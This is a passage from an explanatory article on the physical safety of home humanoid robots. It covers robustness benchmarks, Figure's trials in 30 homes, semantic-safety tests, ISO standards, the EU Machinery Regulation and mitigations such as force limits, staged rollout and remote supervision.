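Two older models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, lost 14.8 and 20.4 points under sensor noise, so developers have made progress on some of these weaknesses. But even in simulation, w²VLA succeeded about a quarter less often when objects were rearranged, and a family rearranges the objects in its kitchen every day.

A robot that copes with reworded instructions may not be following them. In w²VLA, a separate planner interprets the instruction before anything reaches the part that moves the arm, so a paraphrase makes no difference. The models in *LIBERO-Plus* also coped with new wording, but further experiments suggested that they tended to ignore the instruction completely. If told to "keep the pan away from the edge", a robot like that would put the pan in the same place as before.

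*Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark with 19 kinds of change, can distinguish between the two explanations. It paraphrases the instruction or replaces it with an instruction for another task, random words or nothing. If the robot still does the original task without an instruction, it was not relying on the words.

Training can make models more robust. *RobustVLA* (2025) describes a method that trains a model against the most harmful disturbances. Across 17 simulated disturbances, it raised the success rate of a model based on π0 by 12.6 percentage points. On a real robot arm, trained on only 25 demonstrations, it beat π0 by 65.6 points under four types of disturbance. These figures measure whether the robot finished its task, so they don't show whether it did so safely, for example without leaving a pan within reach.

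### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure published results from tests of its humanoid robot, controlled by a model called Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure had collected no data in these homes and kept the model fixed for each task. It gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted a trial as a failure if anyone had to intervene for safety.

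Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to Alexander Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A version that was not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these results come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

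Figure kept everything else the same in the comparison, so this is good evidence that the prior training helps a robot cope with new homes, but it is weak evidence about safety. The 183 failures may include badly folded towels as well as dangerous movements, and the tasks involved no stoves or knives. Even if none of the 420 trials hurt anyone, the rule for clean records would show only that the injury rate is below about 1 in 140 trials. A family that used the robot twice a day would reach 140 uses in ten weeks. The trials also averaged 14 per home, and a robot that copes with a bed once will probably cope with it again, so they provide less evidence than one trial in each of 420 homes would.

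Factory experience adds little evidence that a robot would be safe in a home. An earlier Figure robot worked for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, handling more than 90,000 metal parts, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions for it, so an injury-free record there would be evidence only that the robot was safe with those barriers, which a kitchen doesn't have. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* adds that building a robot to do a task once is much easier than building one to do it hundreds of times a day for years.

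### Questions about physical danger

Researchers have begun to test whether models understand hazards like the hot pan. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues use the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. They built a benchmark called ASIMOV from such cases and compared models' judgements with people's. The highest agreement was 84.3 per cent, from a model that was also given a written set of rules.

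The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, is the subject of *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. Its designers gave real injury reports to a generative model, which turned them into scenarios with possible actions for a robot. The benchmark has three parts:

- **Text:** the model reads a scenario and answers questions such as which injury is most likely.
- **Images:** the model has to follow safety instructions about physical limits.
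- **Video:** the model watches generated clips of situations that could lead to an injury.

*HomeSafeBench* (2025) tests a related skill by having a model explore a home and look for hazards. A robot that does well might notice a pan that someone else left near the edge but could still leave one there itself.

All these benchmarks measure what a model can recognise, which may have little effect on how it moves. Among driving models, scores on questions about causes had almost no correlation with the quality of the planned path. A more direct test would give the robot a hot pan in many simulated kitchens, vary the position of a child, and record where the robot puts the pan. Developers would also need to check that the robot responds to the heat and the child rather than to another feature of the scene.

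*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how Google combines reasoning about such dangers with low-level systems that avoid collisions. Engineers can verify much of the low-level layer with conventional methods. But only the reasoning layer can prevent the accident with the pan, and its reliability depends on a learned model.

### What the robot standards cover

International standards divide robots by where they work and how they move.

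| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around |
| ISO 13482 (2014, under revision) | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial settings |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance actively |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Homes and public places |

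The proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British trade association MTA, identifies the gap between the first three. Work on the standard began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft, an early stage. In a related draft, ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access.

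The only standard written specifically for robots that balance does not cover homes, so it does not apply to a humanoid in a kitchen. Extending it to homes would not be enough, because DIN, the German standards body, says the standard also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. A pan of boiling oil could raise similar problems.

ISO 13482 is the safety standard that most closely fits these robots. The 2014 edition treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, so the manufacturer of a kitchen robot has to consider, for example, how it might mishandle a hot pan. But the standard does not specify how many kitchens to test the robot in or what failure rate to accept. ISO (2024) has circulated a draft revision but had not published the final version by April 2026.

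### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, it requires an outside assessment of safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One example might be a learned system that detects people and stops a robot's arm.

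Cristal Standards (2025), a website on product standards, points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term seems to mean that a machine keeps learning in use, but a manufacturer whose network has fixed weights cannot be sure that the network is exempt. The outside assessment also applies only to safety functions. Deciding where to put the pan is part of a chore, so a network that does this may not need the assessment, even though its decision can lead to a child being burned.

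For self-evolving machines with varying levels of autonomy, the regulation adds several requirements:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
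- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

The first requirement is difficult to meet for a robot marketed as having no defined task. The last is a rare legal demand for an explanation, but while the explanation must be comprehensible, there is no stated requirement that it be faithful. It also protects operators, whereas the regulation classes the child as an "exposed person".

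The rules on stopping allow for a robot that has to balance. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, so a robot could crouch before cutting its power. But machines must also be stable enough not to fall, and a power failure must not cause danger. A humanoid with a sudden electrical fault could fall and break both rules. If the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible. Authorities will have to decide how close a design must come when the robot could fall on a child.

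Until July 2026, the EU planned to apply the AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this to avoid overlap. The European Commission must now write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the change, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

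Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the decision concerning because AI increasingly performs functions that protect workers. The AI Act's own rules for such products will not apply before August 2028 either, so the decision creates a gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, likewise concludes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

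### Making the robot's job smaller

Limiting force and speed is the best-understood way to make a home robot safer. Engineers can measure both, and a simple controller can enforce the limits whatever the network outputs. But the limits make the robot work more slowly, and they don't prevent a fall or a badly placed pan.

Limiting what a home robot does makes it easier to show that the robot is safe. According to SMARTmania, 1X blocks NEO from cooking at first, and owners can mark rooms that it must not enter. A developer who restricts a robot to toys and laundry can list the objects, test them and write a safety case with a stated domain. The restriction has to hold in practice, though, and a robot that never cooks may still pick up a hot pan that somebody else has just used. A temperature sensor in the hand could enforce a rule against carrying anything hot. Engineers could verify that rule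 without understanding the robot's neural network, but they would need other rules for knives and bleach.

Developers can also release robots in stages, beginning in homes without small children. If 1,000 robots each work two hours a day, they will work 60,000 hours in a month. A month without an injury would show that the rate is below about 1 in 20,000 hours, or one injury per home every 27 years. At that rate, a million robots would still injure about 36,500 people a year. The month would also provide little evidence about safety in homes with small children, so developers would need a separate, closely supervised stage for those homes.

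Remote supervision helps with the hazard that force limits miss, because a person usually knows that a pan is hot and that a child might reach it. NEO's owners can schedule sessions in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset guides the robot through an unfamiliar chore. The employee sees the room through cameras at about adult eye height and could overlook a child standing close to the robot's legs. In an early press trial, NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, although a person was controlling all its movements. Remote workers also depend on a wireless connection, and the Machinery Regulation requires that losing it does not create a hazard. A supervised robot must therefore still be able to put down what it is holding and lower itself to the floor without help.
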